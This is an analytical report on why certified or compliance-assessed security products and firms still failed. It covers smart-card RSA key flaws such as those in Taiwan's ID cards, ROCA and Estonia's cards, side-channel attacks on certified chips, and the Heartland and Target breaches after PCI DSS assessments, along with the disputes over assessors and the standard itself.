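The designers had protected the banks' cryptographic keys fairly well but neglected the customers' data. This was partly because British banks had issued cheaper cards that couldn't decrypt a PIN, which saved perhaps $1 on each of 70 million accounts but meant the device had to send the PIN unencrypted. An industry insider told the researchers that the individual modules met or exceeded best practice, but that nobody had told their designers how each module fitted into the security of the whole system.

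Drimer and colleagues also doubted that any cheap device could meet the requirements, because a criminal could slip a thin circuit board into the card slot and read the same line, bypassing every sensor. They hadn't built such a board, but if they were right, the laboratories were certifying cheap devices to a standard that was close to impossible for them to meet.

The researchers asked for the evaluation reports and got contradictory answers. APACS, the British banks' trade association, had approved the Ingenico device after what it called a Common Criteria evaluation. It refused to name the laboratory or release the report, and said it knew of no credible evaluation method under which such reports are public. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran Britain's Common Criteria scheme, replied that reports on certified products must be public.

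The explanation was that the device was "evaluated" but not "certified". A laboratory had assessed it against a Common Criteria Protection Profile, but no national scheme had overseen the work. GCHQ objected only to false claims of certification, so anyone could advertise a product as "Common Criteria Evaluated". People who relied on the evaluation missed the distinction. One of the researchers had seen expert witnesses for the banks cite a terminal's "certified" status in court.

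APACS did not withdraw the devices. It argued that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed, that criminals had simpler methods and that few devices had been compromised. The researchers knew of two criminal cases in which prosecutors alleged thefts of eight-figure sums. Even if APACS was right about the amount of fraud, the devices had still failed a written requirement, so conformance testing had failed as well as security.

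### Taiwan's identity cards: primes that keys shared

Smart-card chips normally undergo the strictest vulnerability analysis in Common Criteria. Some of their worst failures involved RSA, a widely used method for encryption and digital signatures. An RSA key starts with two large primes, p and q. The owner publishes their product, N = p × q, but keeps the primes secret, because anyone who recovers them can compute the private key. There is no publicly known practical way to factor a well-made 2,048-bit N into p and q.

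This protection disappears if the primes are predictable. Suppose one person's N is 8,633 and another's is 8,989. Factoring either number takes some work, but finding their greatest common divisor is easy. The difference between them is 356. Dividing 8,633 by 356 leaves a remainder of 89, and 89 divides 356 exactly. Both numbers therefore contain the prime 89, and dividing each by 89 gives the other primes, 97 and 101. The same method works almost as easily on numbers hundreds of digits long.

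Bernstein, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards*, tried this on keys from Taiwan's national identity cards, which citizens use to file taxes and deal with government agencies online. The public directory contained more than two million 1,024-bit keys. An efficient version of the calculation took 45 minutes on one desktop processor and broke 103 keys.

Forty-six of those keys contained the same prime, the first one after 2⁵¹¹ + 2⁵¹⁰. In binary, this prime is two ones followed almost entirely by zeros. The card's random number generator had evidently produced only zeros, and the software then set the top two bits to one and moved up to the next prime. Other primes consisted of a short repeated pattern, such as 001.

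The researchers then generated every prime that fitted these patterns and tested whether it divided any of the other keys, which brought the number of broken keys to 125. For primes that were close to a pattern but contained a few errors, they used a technique published by Don Coppersmith in 1996, which can reconstruct a whole prime when roughly half its bits are known. In total, they broke 184 keys, nearly half of which shared no prime with any other key.

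SmartFacts' *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards* reports that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified the cards' chip at EAL4+ after T-Systems tested it. The plus sign means the vendor added some stricter requirements to the standard level. The finished card also received a FIPS 140-2 Level 2 certificate after a different laboratory tested it.

Neither certificate covered the failure. The chip included health tests that should have caught such extreme output, but about 10,000 cards were issued with the tests switched off, by the Taiwanese authority's estimate. The Common Criteria certificate left further processing of the random numbers to whoever wrote the card's software. The FIPS certificate applied only in FIPS mode, which turned the tests on, but this mode was optional. Each certificate is defensible on its own terms, but some citizens still received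 keys with no security. Bernstein and colleagues recommend that certifiers prohibit such error-prone options and assess the quality of the random numbers themselves.

When the researchers reported the first 103 keys in April 2012, the authorities revoked and replaced only the affected cards, even though the fault lay in the generator and could affect other cards too. After receiving a longer list in June 2013, the authorities began contacting 408 registration offices to trace and replace the rest of the faulty batch.

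### ROCA: primes with too little randomness

Four years later, a larger failure affected chips from Infineon, one of the biggest makers of security chips. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, showed that an attacker who had only the public key could factor RSA keys generated by Infineon's software library. The attack became known as ROCA. The library was in devices certified under Common Criteria at EAL5+ and under FIPS 140-2, and the paper estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected.

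In this case, the random number generator worked. The problem was what the library did with its output. Every prime had the form

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is a known number, the product of the first few dozen or few hundred primes (2 × 3 × 5 and so on), and "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. Only k and a were random.

The formula was probably meant to save time. A slow chip normally has to test many random numbers before it finds a prime. Because 65,537 is a prime larger than any in M, a number of this form is never divisible by any prime in M, so the chip tests fewer bad candidates. But M was nearly as large as p, so little of p was random. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but k and a together supplied only 99 random bits.

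To break a key, an attacker guesses a, which gives the remainder of p after division by M, and then uses Coppersmith's method to find k. For a 2,048-bit key, this would take around 2²⁵⁵ guesses, far too many to try. Nemec and colleagues noticed that the remainder contained far more information than Coppersmith's method needs, so they replaced M with a smaller number, the product of some of the same primes. The remainders of the powers of 65,537 repeat much sooner when the divisor is smaller, which cut the number of guesses to about 2³⁴, or roughly 20 billion. Each guess took about a fifth of a second to test.

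| Key size | Longest computing time on one processor core | Highest cost on rented computers in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2,048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 bits | 2.8 × 10²⁵ years | Out of reach |
| 4,096 bits | 1.3 billion years | Out of reach |

The average time and cost are half of these figures. The work is easy to split among many machines, so a thousand cores could break any vulnerable 2,048-bit key within two months. (Keys of 3,072 bits are harder to break than longer ones because of the values of M that Infineon chose.) An attacker could identify a vulnerable key in microseconds, because the formula leaves a recognisable pattern in N.

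The flawed code dates from 2012 or earlier, and the researchers reported it to Infineon in February 2017, so it went unnoticed for about five years or more. Without access to the source or compiled code, they worked out the formula from statistical patterns in a large number of keys the cards had generated. An evaluation laboratory could have done the same, whereas no outside test could have found the fixed key in the DUHK case. Nemec and colleagues state that Infineon supplied the library without source code even for certification, so the evaluators may have had less information than one might expect at EAL5+.

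### The warning that didn't reach Estonia

A finished smart card is usually a stack of certified parts. One vendor gets a certificate for the chip and its cryptographic library, another builds an operating system on top, and a third may add an application for passports or signatures. Each evaluation relies on the earlier ones, so a vendor building on a certified part only has to show that it used that part correctly. This saves money and avoids repeated work, but an error in an early component carries over into every product built on it.

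*Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) mapped these dependencies from certification documents. Seventy-seven other certified products relied, directly or indirectly, on the certificate of an Infineon chip with the ROCA-vulnerable library, more than on any other certificate.

Estonia's identity cards, which Estonians use to sign documents and vote online, had a similar problem. Nemec and colleagues found vulnerable 2,048-bit keys on about 55% of the cards in a random sample of 130,152 citizens. All 4,414 cards they sampled from e-residents, foreigners with Estonian digital identities, were vulnerable.

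On 20 June 2017, every EU member state received a warning through the channel that EU governments use to report electronic identity incidents. According to Janovsky and colleagues, it came from an affected Austrian health-service provider and mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library that affected RSA key generation. The warning listed two vulnerable card products and the company that had built them. It did not name Infineon, and the Estonian government didn't realise that its own cards were affected. The government learned of the problem only in early September, seven months after Infineon did and shortly before municipal elections with online voting.

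Janovsky and colleagues checked whether the Estonians could have used the public certificates to link the notice to their own cards. The certificates of the two Austrian products led to an Infineon chip that included version 1.02.013 of the RSA library. More than a hundred other certificates referred to that chip, but the certificate for Estonia's cards did not, because Estonia used a different Infineon chip with the same library. An analyst would have had to realise that the library was the common factor and search for every chip that contained it. An expert could have done this, but the notice gave little reason to start looking.

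Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November and began issuing new digital credentials for them. Officials had found no sign of misuse at that point, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). Breaking a key would have cost about $20,000 on average, so stealing enough identities to swing an election would have been expensive, but many criminals could have afforded to impersonate one chosen citizen.

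### Leaks through timing and electromagnetic signals

A chip can also leak a sound key while computing correct results. The four attacks here target the secret number used to create each ECDSA signature, which was also the weak point in the YubiKey FIPS case. If the chip finishes slightly sooner when that number is small, an attacker can time many signatures, pick out the fast ones and use them to calculate the private key.

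Two research teams published attacks of this type in 2019. TPM-Fail affected an STMicroelectronics security chip that computers use to store keys. The chip had received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+ in 2018, about a year before the flaw became public. Minerva affected the Athena IDProtect smart card, certified in 2012. The flaw probably came from an Atmel library certified in 2009, ten years before the disclosure. Janovsky and colleagues count both among the critical flaws in products with high assurance levels.

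Atmel's library offered two versions of its elliptic-curve functions, one secure and one fast. According to the library's Security Target, the fast version had no protection against attackers who measure the chip's power consumption. The card's developers seem to have used the fast version by mistake. As in Taiwan, the underlying component's certificate came with a condition that the product built on it didn't meet, and the second evaluation didn't catch this.

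The other two attacks measured the electromagnetic signals a chip gives off as it works. In 2021, researchers recovered a cryptographic key from Google's Titan security key, which contained an NXP chip. Janovsky and colleagues traced the flaw to a cryptographic library with a certificate from 2010, and found 15 more certificates that refer to it, mostly for electronic passports.

EUCLEAK, published in 2024 by Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab, describes another attack on Infineon's library, which the YubiKey 5 uses. When the library produced a signature, it used a version of Euclid's algorithm in one step, and the time this step took depended on a secret number. Roche reported that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of vulnerability analysis. The attacker needs physical access to the device, expensive equipment and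 considerable skill, so the risk to most YubiKey owners was low. But evaluators are supposed to assume that an attacker with high attack potential has these resources.

Fewer people probably looked for the flaw than the figure of 80 evaluations suggests. A laboratory that accepts an earlier certificate for the library, or builds on its own previous work, adds little new scrutiny of the code.

### "The certificate never promised that"

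A Common Criteria certificate doesn't guarantee that a product is free of flaws, and this is a good defense of the Windows 2000 certification. The profile openly listed its assumptions, and Microsoft's customers were mostly using the product outside them. The same defense doesn't work for the PIN-entry devices, which failed the requirements that their evaluators were supposed to check.

For the chips, the reply is weaker than it looks, because extracting a secret key is the most obvious thing an attacker with high attack potential would attempt. A certificate can't guarantee that the evaluators found every flaw, but customers pay for this level of scrutiny because they expect it to find flaws that expose the key.

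The evaluators missed new examples of familiar types of attack, which is harder to excuse than missing an entirely new type. ROCA took original research, and evaluators with a deadline can't be expected to invent new mathematics, but the attack used Coppersmith's method, which was two decades old by then and which Bernstein and colleagues had used against certified smart cards in 2013. Timing attacks were also well known long before 2019.

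### What happened to the certificates

CRoCS's *Public disclosure* lists Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu among the companies that had already released updates and guidance for ROCA. The cards themselves were harder to fix because the library is often stored in read-only memory. Owners could generate keys elsewhere and load them onto the card, choose a less vulnerable key length, or replace the card.

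Finding out what happened to the certificates is much harder. Common Criteria schemes don't have to publish the reason when a certificate ends early, so an outsider often can't tell a withdrawal from an ordinary expiry. Janovsky and colleagues recommend that schemes give a reason, partly because the vendor has little incentive to do so. They also found certificate updates in which the vendor argued that a known vulnerability was outside the evaluation's scope, and the reasoning was in a confidential report.

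*Chain of trust* (Janovsky et al.) describes four certificates that a scheme archived together after a vulnerability was found. The vendor reused those evaluation results to get new certificates quickly. In some cases, vendors narrowed the certificate's scope instead of fixing the flaw. This can be reasonable when a component can't be updated, but the buyer may still receive a product with the vulnerable function. An electronic passport application certified after the four replacements still cited the compromised components in its certificate, but its Security Target omitted them.

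## Case reports: firms breached after passing PCI DSS assessments

The breaches at Heartland Payment Systems and Target show how hard it is to settle afterwards whether a firm that passed a PCI DSS assessment met the standard when its card data was stolen. Researchers who break a smart-card chip can check whether the evaluators examined that exact version, but a firm's network keeps changing, so investigators have to reconstruct its state on the day of the theft. The firm, its bank, its assessor and the card companies all have a financial stake in what the investigators conclude.

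### Heartland Payment Systems

Heartland, of Princeton, New Jersey, processed card payments for more than 250,000 merchants. The details of about four billion transactions a year passed through its systems between shops' terminals and the card networks. *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010) records a workshop that the company's chief executive, Robert Carr, led at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia in August 2009, so it gives the breached company's account.

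The intruders used SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases, and a website often builds a command by inserting a visitor's text into a template. If the code doesn't keep that text separate from the command, a visitor can type something that the database will run as a command. Heartland's faulty code was in an old web form, and it let the intruders into the corporate network, which was separate from the network that processed payments.

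They then spent almost six months looking for a way onto the payment network while evading several antivirus products. Once there, they installed a "sniffer", a program that copies data as it passes, and collected card numbers, expiry dates and some cardholders' names.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2001 | A programmer writes the vulnerable web form |
| Late 2007 | Intruders exploit it and enter the corporate network |
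| April 2008 | The assessor, Trustwave, finds Heartland compliant |
| About June 2008 | The theft of card data begins |
| 20 January 2009 | Heartland discloses the breach |
| March 2009 | Visa removes Heartland from its list of compliant processors |
| August 2009 | Heartland's costs have passed $32 million |

*Heartland breach shows why compliance is not enough* (Vijayan, 2010) reports that thieves took data on about 130 million cards from Heartland, the largest theft of its kind at the time. The company lost half its market value immediately after the breach.

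SC Magazine's *Is PCI working?*, written in the week of the disclosure, offers the usual defence of the assessor, that an assessment shows compliance only at the time it is done. By this argument, Heartland might have complied in April and stopped complying, perhaps as soon as the next day, before the hackers got in.

The dates don't support this defence. The web form had been vulnerable for years, and assessors passed Heartland several times in that time. By April 2008, the intruders were already in the corporate network. Either the assessor missed a flaw it should have found, or the flaw was outside the scope of the assessment. Carr's advice to give auditors a wide scope suggests the second. But PCI DSS covers systems that could affect the security of the payment network, which evidently included the corporate network.

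The supermarket chain Hannaford was certified in February 2008 while malware was intercepting its customers' card data, according to a Massachusetts report quoted in SC Magazine.

After the breach, Carr insisted that Heartland had implemented every control in the standard. He later said in the Star Tribune's *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014) that Trustwave's report was full of "glaring errors" and had overlooked one of Heartland's data centres. This criticism undermines his earlier claim, since a report that omitted a data centre is poor evidence that every control was in place.

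He also told the newspaper that even a correct assessment couldn't have prevented the breach. This seems too pessimistic, because he had said at the workshop that criminals had used the same method many times in the preceding months, and that assessors might have spotted the flaw if they had shared information about attacks. Researchers have since tested scanning companies on deliberately flawed websites, and those tests are better evidence of what such checks can find.

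### Target

John Mulligan, the chief financial officer of the American retailer Target, described its breach to senators in March 2014, in testimony published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015). *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the committee's staff, adds many details. The staff relied on press reports and published analyses because Target had not finished its own investigation, so parts of their account are less certain than Mulligan's.

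The attackers started with Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania that had remote access to Target's network for billing and project management. They reportedly sent Fazio emails containing malware and stole its password. Fazio was reportedly using a free antivirus program that didn't scan in real time.

Mulligan confirmed that the intruders used a contractor's credentials to enter the outermost part of Target's network. Target didn't yet know how they had moved further in with higher-level credentials. One theory is that they exploited a default account in management software. They then installed malware on the tills, where it copied card details from memory before Target's systems encrypted them. A version of this malware sold on criminal forums for around $2,000.

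| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2013 | Target's assessor certifies it as compliant; attackers steal Fazio's password at about this time |
| 12 November | Intruders enter Target's network |
| 15–28 November | They test their malware on a small number of tills |
| About 28 November | Target's antivirus software detects suspicious activity |
| 30 November | Most tills are infected; the intruders install software for sending the data out, which triggers alerts |
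| 2 December | They update that software, triggering more alerts, and card data starts to leave the network |
| 12 December | The Justice Department notifies Target of suspicious card activity |
| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes the malware from nearly all tills |
| 19 December | Target announces the theft of data on about 40 million cards |
| 10 January 2014 | Target announces the theft of personal details of up to 70 million people |

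Target had the alarms that a careful assessor would look for. Its systems logged more than a billion events a day, and software reduced these to a few hundred for the security staff to review. Mulligan acknowledged that the staff had seen and evaluated some of the intruders' activity. According to press reports cited by the committee's staff, Target did not act on the alerts and had not let its detection software delete the malware automatically. The alerts had the generic name "malware.binary", so employees may have taken them for false alarms.

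An assessor can verify in September that a firm has detection software and people who read its alerts, but not how those people will judge a particular alert on 30 November. Target met about 300 requirements, by Mulligan's account, but its security staff's decision mattered most that day.

The scope of the assessment also mattered. Target told investors that its assessor had approved "the portion of our network that handles payment card information". The intruders started outside that portion, probably in a billing system. PCI DSS required two-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone, for remote access to the payment network. The billing system wasn't technically part of that network, and Target rarely asked minor contractors for a second factor, according to a former manager.

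*Data Breach Findings and Mitigation Actions for the Payment System*, a slide deck by Visa staff (Jones and Chan, 2015), describes separating the payment network from the rest of the business as "strongly recommended" under the standard. If the separation fails, an intruder can reach the payment network from systems that the assessor had no reason to examine closely.

The Senate Commerce Committee's staff also named requirements that Target may have broken, including those to remove unneeded default accounts and monitor critical system files. These suspicions are reasonable, but the one about default accounts depends on the unconfirmed theory about the management software. Target eventually reported costs of $248 million, according to a summary that beSpacific quotes.

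In both cases, the thieves collected card data where it was readable, on Heartland's internal network and in the memory of Target's tills. PCI DSS required firms to encrypt card data crossing open, public networks, but not data crossing private ones. The thieves therefore used a gap in the standard, whatever requirements the firms also broke. The Massachusetts report drew this conclusion from the Hannaford breach and called the standard ineffective "in light of the need for encryption". Heartland responded to its breach by designing terminals, at $300 to $500 each, that encrypted card details as soon as a customer swiped the card.

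### Trustwave's record

The Star Tribune found at least six companies besides Target that were breached after a clean review from Trustwave. One was the card processor RBS WorldPay, which passed in July 2008. About three months later, a gang took more than $9.4 million from cash machines around the world in 12 hours. WorldPay's general counsel called the assessment "a little less than stellar". Another was the hosting company Hosting.com, which received its report in June 2012 and lost control of a server holding medical groups' data that October.

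A former Trustwave assessor told the newspaper that he completed about one assessment a week and routinely saw errors in the firm's reports. He said an employee on a $100,000 salary could earn another $30,000 to $50,000 by producing as many assessments as possible. Payment by volume gives assessors an obvious reason to rush. Economists have also studied what happens when the audited party pays the auditor.

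This record doesn't establish that Trustwave was worse than its competitors. Trustwave was the largest assessor and had done thousands of assessments, most with no known breach afterwards. Even an average firm of that size would have had several clients breached. Comparing assessors would require knowing how many clients each had and how many of those were breached, but Visa and Mastercard keep the lists of merchants and their assessors secret. Most of the witnesses who called Trustwave lax were anonymous, and Trustwave declined to comment.

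The lawsuits haven't settled the matter either. In 2012, a South Carolina taxpayer sued Trustwave, which had provided security services to the state's tax department, after hackers breached the department and exposed about 3.6 million Social Security numbers. A federal judge dismissed the case because the taxpayer hadn't shown that anyone had stolen her information.

A second suit followed a breach of about two million card numbers at the processor Euronet, where a software vendor had failed to switch on encryption. Trustwave's contract with Euronet included PCI DSS assessments, vulnerability scans and penetration tests. According to JD Supra, a Delaware court dismissed several claims based on implied warranties but let others proceed to the exchange of evidence. Neither ruling decided whether Trustwave had done its work badly.

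The Heartland dispute lasted longest. About a decade after the breach, Dark Reading's *Insurers Sue Trustwave for $30M Over '08 Heartland Data Breach* reported that Lexington and Beazley, which had paid out roughly $30 million, were suing Trustwave for professional malpractice. Trustwave had already asked a court to reject their claims as meritless. The parties were still in litigation in March 2024, when Wallace, in *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, considered Trustwave's request to resolve all remaining issues without a trial.

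### Visa's claim that no breached firm was compliant

Visa argued that such firms hadn't actually been compliant. In March 2009, its chief enterprise risk officer, Ellen Richey, told a conference that no breached firm had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach (CU Times, 2009). She said the Heartland breach should never have happened, and Computerworld took her to mean that vigilance about compliance would have prevented it. Richey repeated the general claim at a 2014 Senate hearing where Target's chief financial officer was also present.

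Visa concludes that the breaches reflect badly on the firms and that the standard remains sound. It reasons that a firm complies with PCI DSS only if it meets every requirement all the time, and that investigators have found at least one unmet requirement at every breached firm.

This argument needs a third premise, that the unmet requirement let the thieves in. A firm can fail to comply because a policy document is out of date, which would not give thieves a way in. The telecommunications company Verizon, which investigates card breaches and also assesses firms against the standard, supports Visa's factual claim. Verizon (2016) reports that none of the breached firms it had investigated in 11 years was fully compliant at the time of the breach. But it cautions that its data on unmet requirements does not indicate what caused the breaches.

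#### Could anything refute it?

According to Vijayan (2015), the PCI Security Standards Council argued that fully compliant companies cannot be breached, so any breached company must have been non-compliant. If the breach itself is the proof of non-compliance, the claim is true by definition, and no breach could count as evidence against the standard.

Visa's version of the claim is better. Visa based it on forensic reviews, so a single breached firm with a clean forensic report would refute it. Visa also conceded, in a statement reproduced by Dissent (2009) in *Pointer*, that compliance does not rule out a breach.

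Such a report is unlikely in practice because some of the requirements are very broad. For example, firms must address common coding vulnerabilities and protect their software against known ones. An investigator who finds the vulnerability that the intruders used has therefore often also found an unmet requirement, so calling the firm non-compliant adds little information beyond the fact that it had a vulnerability.

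If the web form made Heartland non-compliant in 2008, it had done so for years, including every time an assessor passed the firm. Visa can therefore defend the standard this way only by admitting that those assessments were wrong. A sound standard is little use to a bank or merchant that relies on an attestation if assessors can't tell which firms meet it.

#### How many other firms would fail?

Visa's claim also lacks a base rate of noncompliance. If nearly every firm violates some requirement, nearly every breached firm will too, even if compliance does nothing to prevent breaches.

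Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* gives results from interim checks, which take place several months before a firm's annual assessment and therefore catch controls that have lapsed. In 2023, only 14.3% of firms met every requirement at this check, although nearly all had passed a previous assessment. The share had peaked at 55.4% in 2016 and fallen every year since 2020. Verizon attributes part of the latest drop to preparations for version 4.0 of the standard.

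In 2013, the year of the Target breach, Verizon put the share of compliant firms in its sample at 11.1%. A victim chosen at random from that sample would have had an 89% chance of being non-compliant. The chance that ten such victims would all be non-compliant is 0.889¹⁰, or about 31%. For fifty it is 0.3%, so a long enough run of non-compliant victims would be evidence that compliance helps. But Richey doesn't say in her written testimony how many investigations she was relying on. Also, most breached merchants were small, and small merchants probably comply less often than firms that pay Verizon for an assessment.

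Full compliance is rare partly because a firm must meet every requirement at once. If lapses occur independently, a firm that meets each of 300 requirements 99% of the time will meet all 300 only about 5% of the time. The firms in Verizon's 2023 sample were missing 4.5% of the required controls on average, which would be 13 or 14 out of 300. "Non-compliant" can therefore describe a firm with one late patch as well as a firm with no working firewall.

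Verizon's figures also have weaknesses. Verizon sells assessments and compliance advice, so it benefits if customers believe that compliance is hard to maintain. Breat's *Beyond PCI* puts Verizon's total at 20,000 compliance assessments since 2012, but the samples behind the annual percentages seem to be much smaller. The published figures fit samples of about 63 firms in 2023 and 34 in 2022, so the 14.3% for 2023 would represent nine firms. The figure for 2015 also differs between reports, from 37.1% in the 2016 edition to 48.4% in the 2024 edition. The exact rate is uncertain, but in every year from 2013 to 2023 a large share of assessed firms failed the interim check.

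A comparison of breached and unbreached firms would be better evidence for Visa's position than a list of breached firms, and Verizon attempted such a comparison for 2015. Average compliance across the standard's twelve groups of requirements was 42 percentage points lower at breached firms than at firms undergoing interim checks. The largest difference, 86 points, was in logging and monitoring. The forensic investigators judged compliance less strictly than the assessors did, which should have made the breached firms look more compliant.

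This suggests that firms with poor controls suffer more breaches. But most of the breached firms had no PCI DSS attestation, and none were Verizon's assessment clients. The two groups probably also differed in size, budget and expertise. Breached firms did slightly better in only one area, encrypting card data on public networks. That encryption wouldn't have protected the data on Heartland's internal network or in Target's tills.

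### The industry's best reply

The card industry can fairly respond that firms do lapse between assessments and that nobody should blame an assessor for those lapses. Visa's report of Richey's speech describes the annual assessment as a minimum and compliance as a continuing effort. Firms that had passed their last assessment often failed interim checks within the year, which supports this view.

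Visa's forensic evidence supports the same conclusion. Jones and Chan reported that most large American merchants that suffered breaches had completed a PCI DSS assessment beforehand, but that the environment "did not reflect what was assessed". None of the small merchants had completed one. The quoted phrase could mean that a firm's compliance lapsed because it changed its network after the assessment, or that it had shown the assessor only part of the network.

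Later versions of PCI DSS were meant to address the problem. Version 3.2 increased the scrutiny of service providers. Version 4.0, which took effect in 2024, brought stricter validation, according to Verizon, and put more emphasis on whether a control achieves its purpose. It also requires online shops to keep an inventory of the scripts on their payment pages, because thieves had begun to steal card details as customers typed them. Verizon complained that many firms had taken a "fire and forget" approach under the previous version, installing controls without checking that they kept working. It thought it was too early to judge whether version 4.0 would change this.

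The reply works better for Target than for Heartland, whose flaw predated the assessments. Even where the reply holds, it limits what a customer can infer from an attestation. Verizon, in a report quoted by Digital Transactions, writes that an attestation proves compliance only "at that moment". If most firms fall out of compliance within months, a months-old attestation is weak evidence of current security.

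Visa has also tried to make stolen data useless. Chip cards generate a one-time code for each payment, and tokenisation replaces the card number with a substitute that a thief can't easily use elsewhere. Under Visa's *Account information security program and PCI*, eligible merchants no longer have to verify their compliance if at least 75% of their transactions use chip terminals, approved encryption or tokens. Visa evidently trusts these technologies enough to waive the assessment for these merchants.

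### Who pays after a breach

Much of the argument about whether a breached firm was compliant is about money. Visa's rules require merchants and service providers to comply at all times. If one doesn't, Visa can charge the bank responsible for it a penalty, and the bank can recover the money from the merchant if their contract allows. Visa may waive the penalty if a forensic investigation finds no evidence of non-compliance before or during the breach. People in the industry call this a "safe harbour".

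Even if a firm has passed an assessment, it needs a clean forensic report after a breach to qualify for the safe harbour. By Visa's own account, no breached firm had received one by 2014. Target warned investors that it expected to be found non-compliant, despite its certificate from September, because breached companies almost always are.

Assessors carry less of the risk. A lawyer who specialises in data breaches told the Star Tribune that most assessors' contracts limit their liability. The dates on the assessment report may protect them further. Garrison (2009), writing on a mailing list about breaches, suggested that the assessor would be in trouble only if the breach occurred during the assessment. At any other time, the merchant would be at fault for failing to stay compliant. This is one practitioner's opinion, but under such a rule an assessor would be at risk for only a few weeks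 a year, and the client would be blamed for later breaches even if the assessor had overlooked the flaw that caused them.

These arrangements give each party a reason to describe the same breach differently. A merchant that can show it was compliant may escape a penalty, while a finding of non-compliance protects the reputation of the card companies' standard and lets them charge the bank. The assessor does best if the firm complied during the assessment and lapsed afterwards. Any of them may be right, and the threat of penalties probably encourages firms to maintain their controls between assessments. But outsiders can rarely check, because, as Verizon acknowledges, the details of control failures seldom become public. Visa's claim therefore depends largely on reports that only the interested parties have read.

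## Expert reviews of the rules and controlled tests of the assessors

Researchers can find out how good an assessment is without waiting for a breach or for the card companies to release their records. They can read the rules and work out what a firm could leave undone while still complying. They can also give assessors a product with flaws the researchers already know about and count how many the assessors report.

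### Failures inside a Common Criteria laboratory

Patel, who evaluated network and server products between 2019 and 2021, sorts what goes wrong into nine classes, in the order of an evaluation.

| Stage | Typical failure | Main cause, according to Patel |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The boundary is too wide, too narrow or full of assumptions | Vendor's decisions |
| Choice of Protection Profile | The product lacks something the profile demands | Vendor's decisions |
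| Claims | The product doesn't behave as its Security Target states | Vendor's decisions |
| Evidence | Documents or test records don't support the verdict | Vendor's decisions, and habits on both sides |
| Cryptography | The vendor can't document or validate parts it bought from others | Vendor's decisions |
| Test coverage | Tests reach less of the product than the certificate implies | Vendor's decisions |
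| Vulnerability analysis | A limited search passes for a determined attack | Evaluation model |
| Guidance | The instructions don't lead to the evaluated configuration | Vendor's decisions |
| After certification | The product and its settings change, but the certificate doesn't | Evaluation model |

Some products don't match the claims in their Security Target. The document may list twelve cipher suites when the device offers nine, or describe full checking of digital certificates when the device accepts one it should reject. Vendors rarely intend this. They copy text from an earlier product's Security Target, or base the claims on a specification sheet instead of the version they send to the laboratory. Sometimes the product has the feature, but users turn it off when they follow the instructions for the evaluated configuration.

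Evaluators are well placed to catch these mismatches because the prescribed tests compare each claim with the device's network traffic. The vendor may respond by amending the Security Target to claim less. If the claim was optional, the vendor can get an accurate certificate this way without improving the product.

Gaps in test coverage are harder to spot, because a product can pass every prescribed test and still have large untested areas. Patel found that testing was most thorough where it was easiest. Many network devices act both as servers, which accept connections, and as clients, which start them. Testing a server is routine, since the evaluator's own computer starts each connection and can vary one setting at a time. To test a client, the evaluator has to make the device itself start unusual connections, which some devices offer no good way to do. Evaluators sometimes resorted to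 copying their testing tools onto the device. The certificate shows a pass whether or not the client was tested as thoroughly as the server.

Requirements about failure are also hard to test. A device may have to refuse to start if its self-test fails, but an evaluator often can't make a working device fail its self-test. The vendor then supplies a modified version with a way to trigger the fault, so the evaluator tests something slightly different from what customers buy.

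The tests also check one requirement at a time. A device might correctly detect revoked certificates and resume interrupted connections, but no test covers what happens when it resumes a connection after the certificate has been revoked. The YubiKey FIPS flaw was probably of this type.

The vulnerability analysis is meant to find what the scripted tests miss, but under a Protection Profile it starts from public sources and assumes an attacker with basic skills and equipment. Patel adds that evaluators search public sources by component name, so an evaluator who doesn't know that a device contains an old encryption library won't look up that library's known flaws. The search also misses any flaw published after it is done. It is still an easy way to catch old, known flaws if the vendor supplies an honest list of components.

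After certification, customers face the same patch dilemma as users of FIPS modules. They can also leave the evaluated configuration without noticing, for instance by enabling an old cipher suite for one outdated program or forgetting to undo a change made while troubleshooting. Others never set up the evaluated configuration, because the instructions are in a separate Common Criteria supplement that many administrators don't know exists.

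Patel's most useful suggestion is a command that reports whether a device is in its evaluated configuration. This looks feasible, because cryptographic modules have had approved-mode indicators for years.

Patel attributes seven of the nine classes of failure to decisions that vendors control and two to the evaluation model itself. This split is weak evidence about who is to blame. Patel included a type of failure only if it recurred across vendors, matched an identifiable step in the evaluation method, and was something a product team could have prevented. The last condition favours failures that vendors cause and would tend to exclude those caused by an evaluator who rushed the work or went easy on a paying customer.

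The study has other limits, most of which Patel acknowledges. The first-hand experience comes from one evaluator at one laboratory, and confidentiality rules out examples from clients. Patel had least direct experience of vulnerability analysis, and relied on public documents for that class and for drift after certification. The study explains convincingly how a certified product can have untested parts, but it gives no frequencies, so a buyer can't use it to estimate how many products have them.

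### Reading three standards line by line

In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues examined the rules rather than the evaluators' work, asking what could still go wrong at an organisation that followed a standard perfectly. They chose PCI DSS version 3.2 and two US standards: IRS Publication 1075, which protects federal tax information, and NERC CIP 007-6, which covers the security of computers that run the electricity grid.

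At least three researchers read each standard independently and logged every passage that could lead to poor security if somebody followed it literally. They kept an issue only if they all agreed on it. They found 148 issues and rated the risk of each by combining the probability of trouble with the severity of the result.

| Standard | Controls | Issues | Extremely high risk | High | Moderate | Low |
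|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | 309 | 81 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 34 |
| PCI DSS 3.2 | 851 | 46 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 16 |
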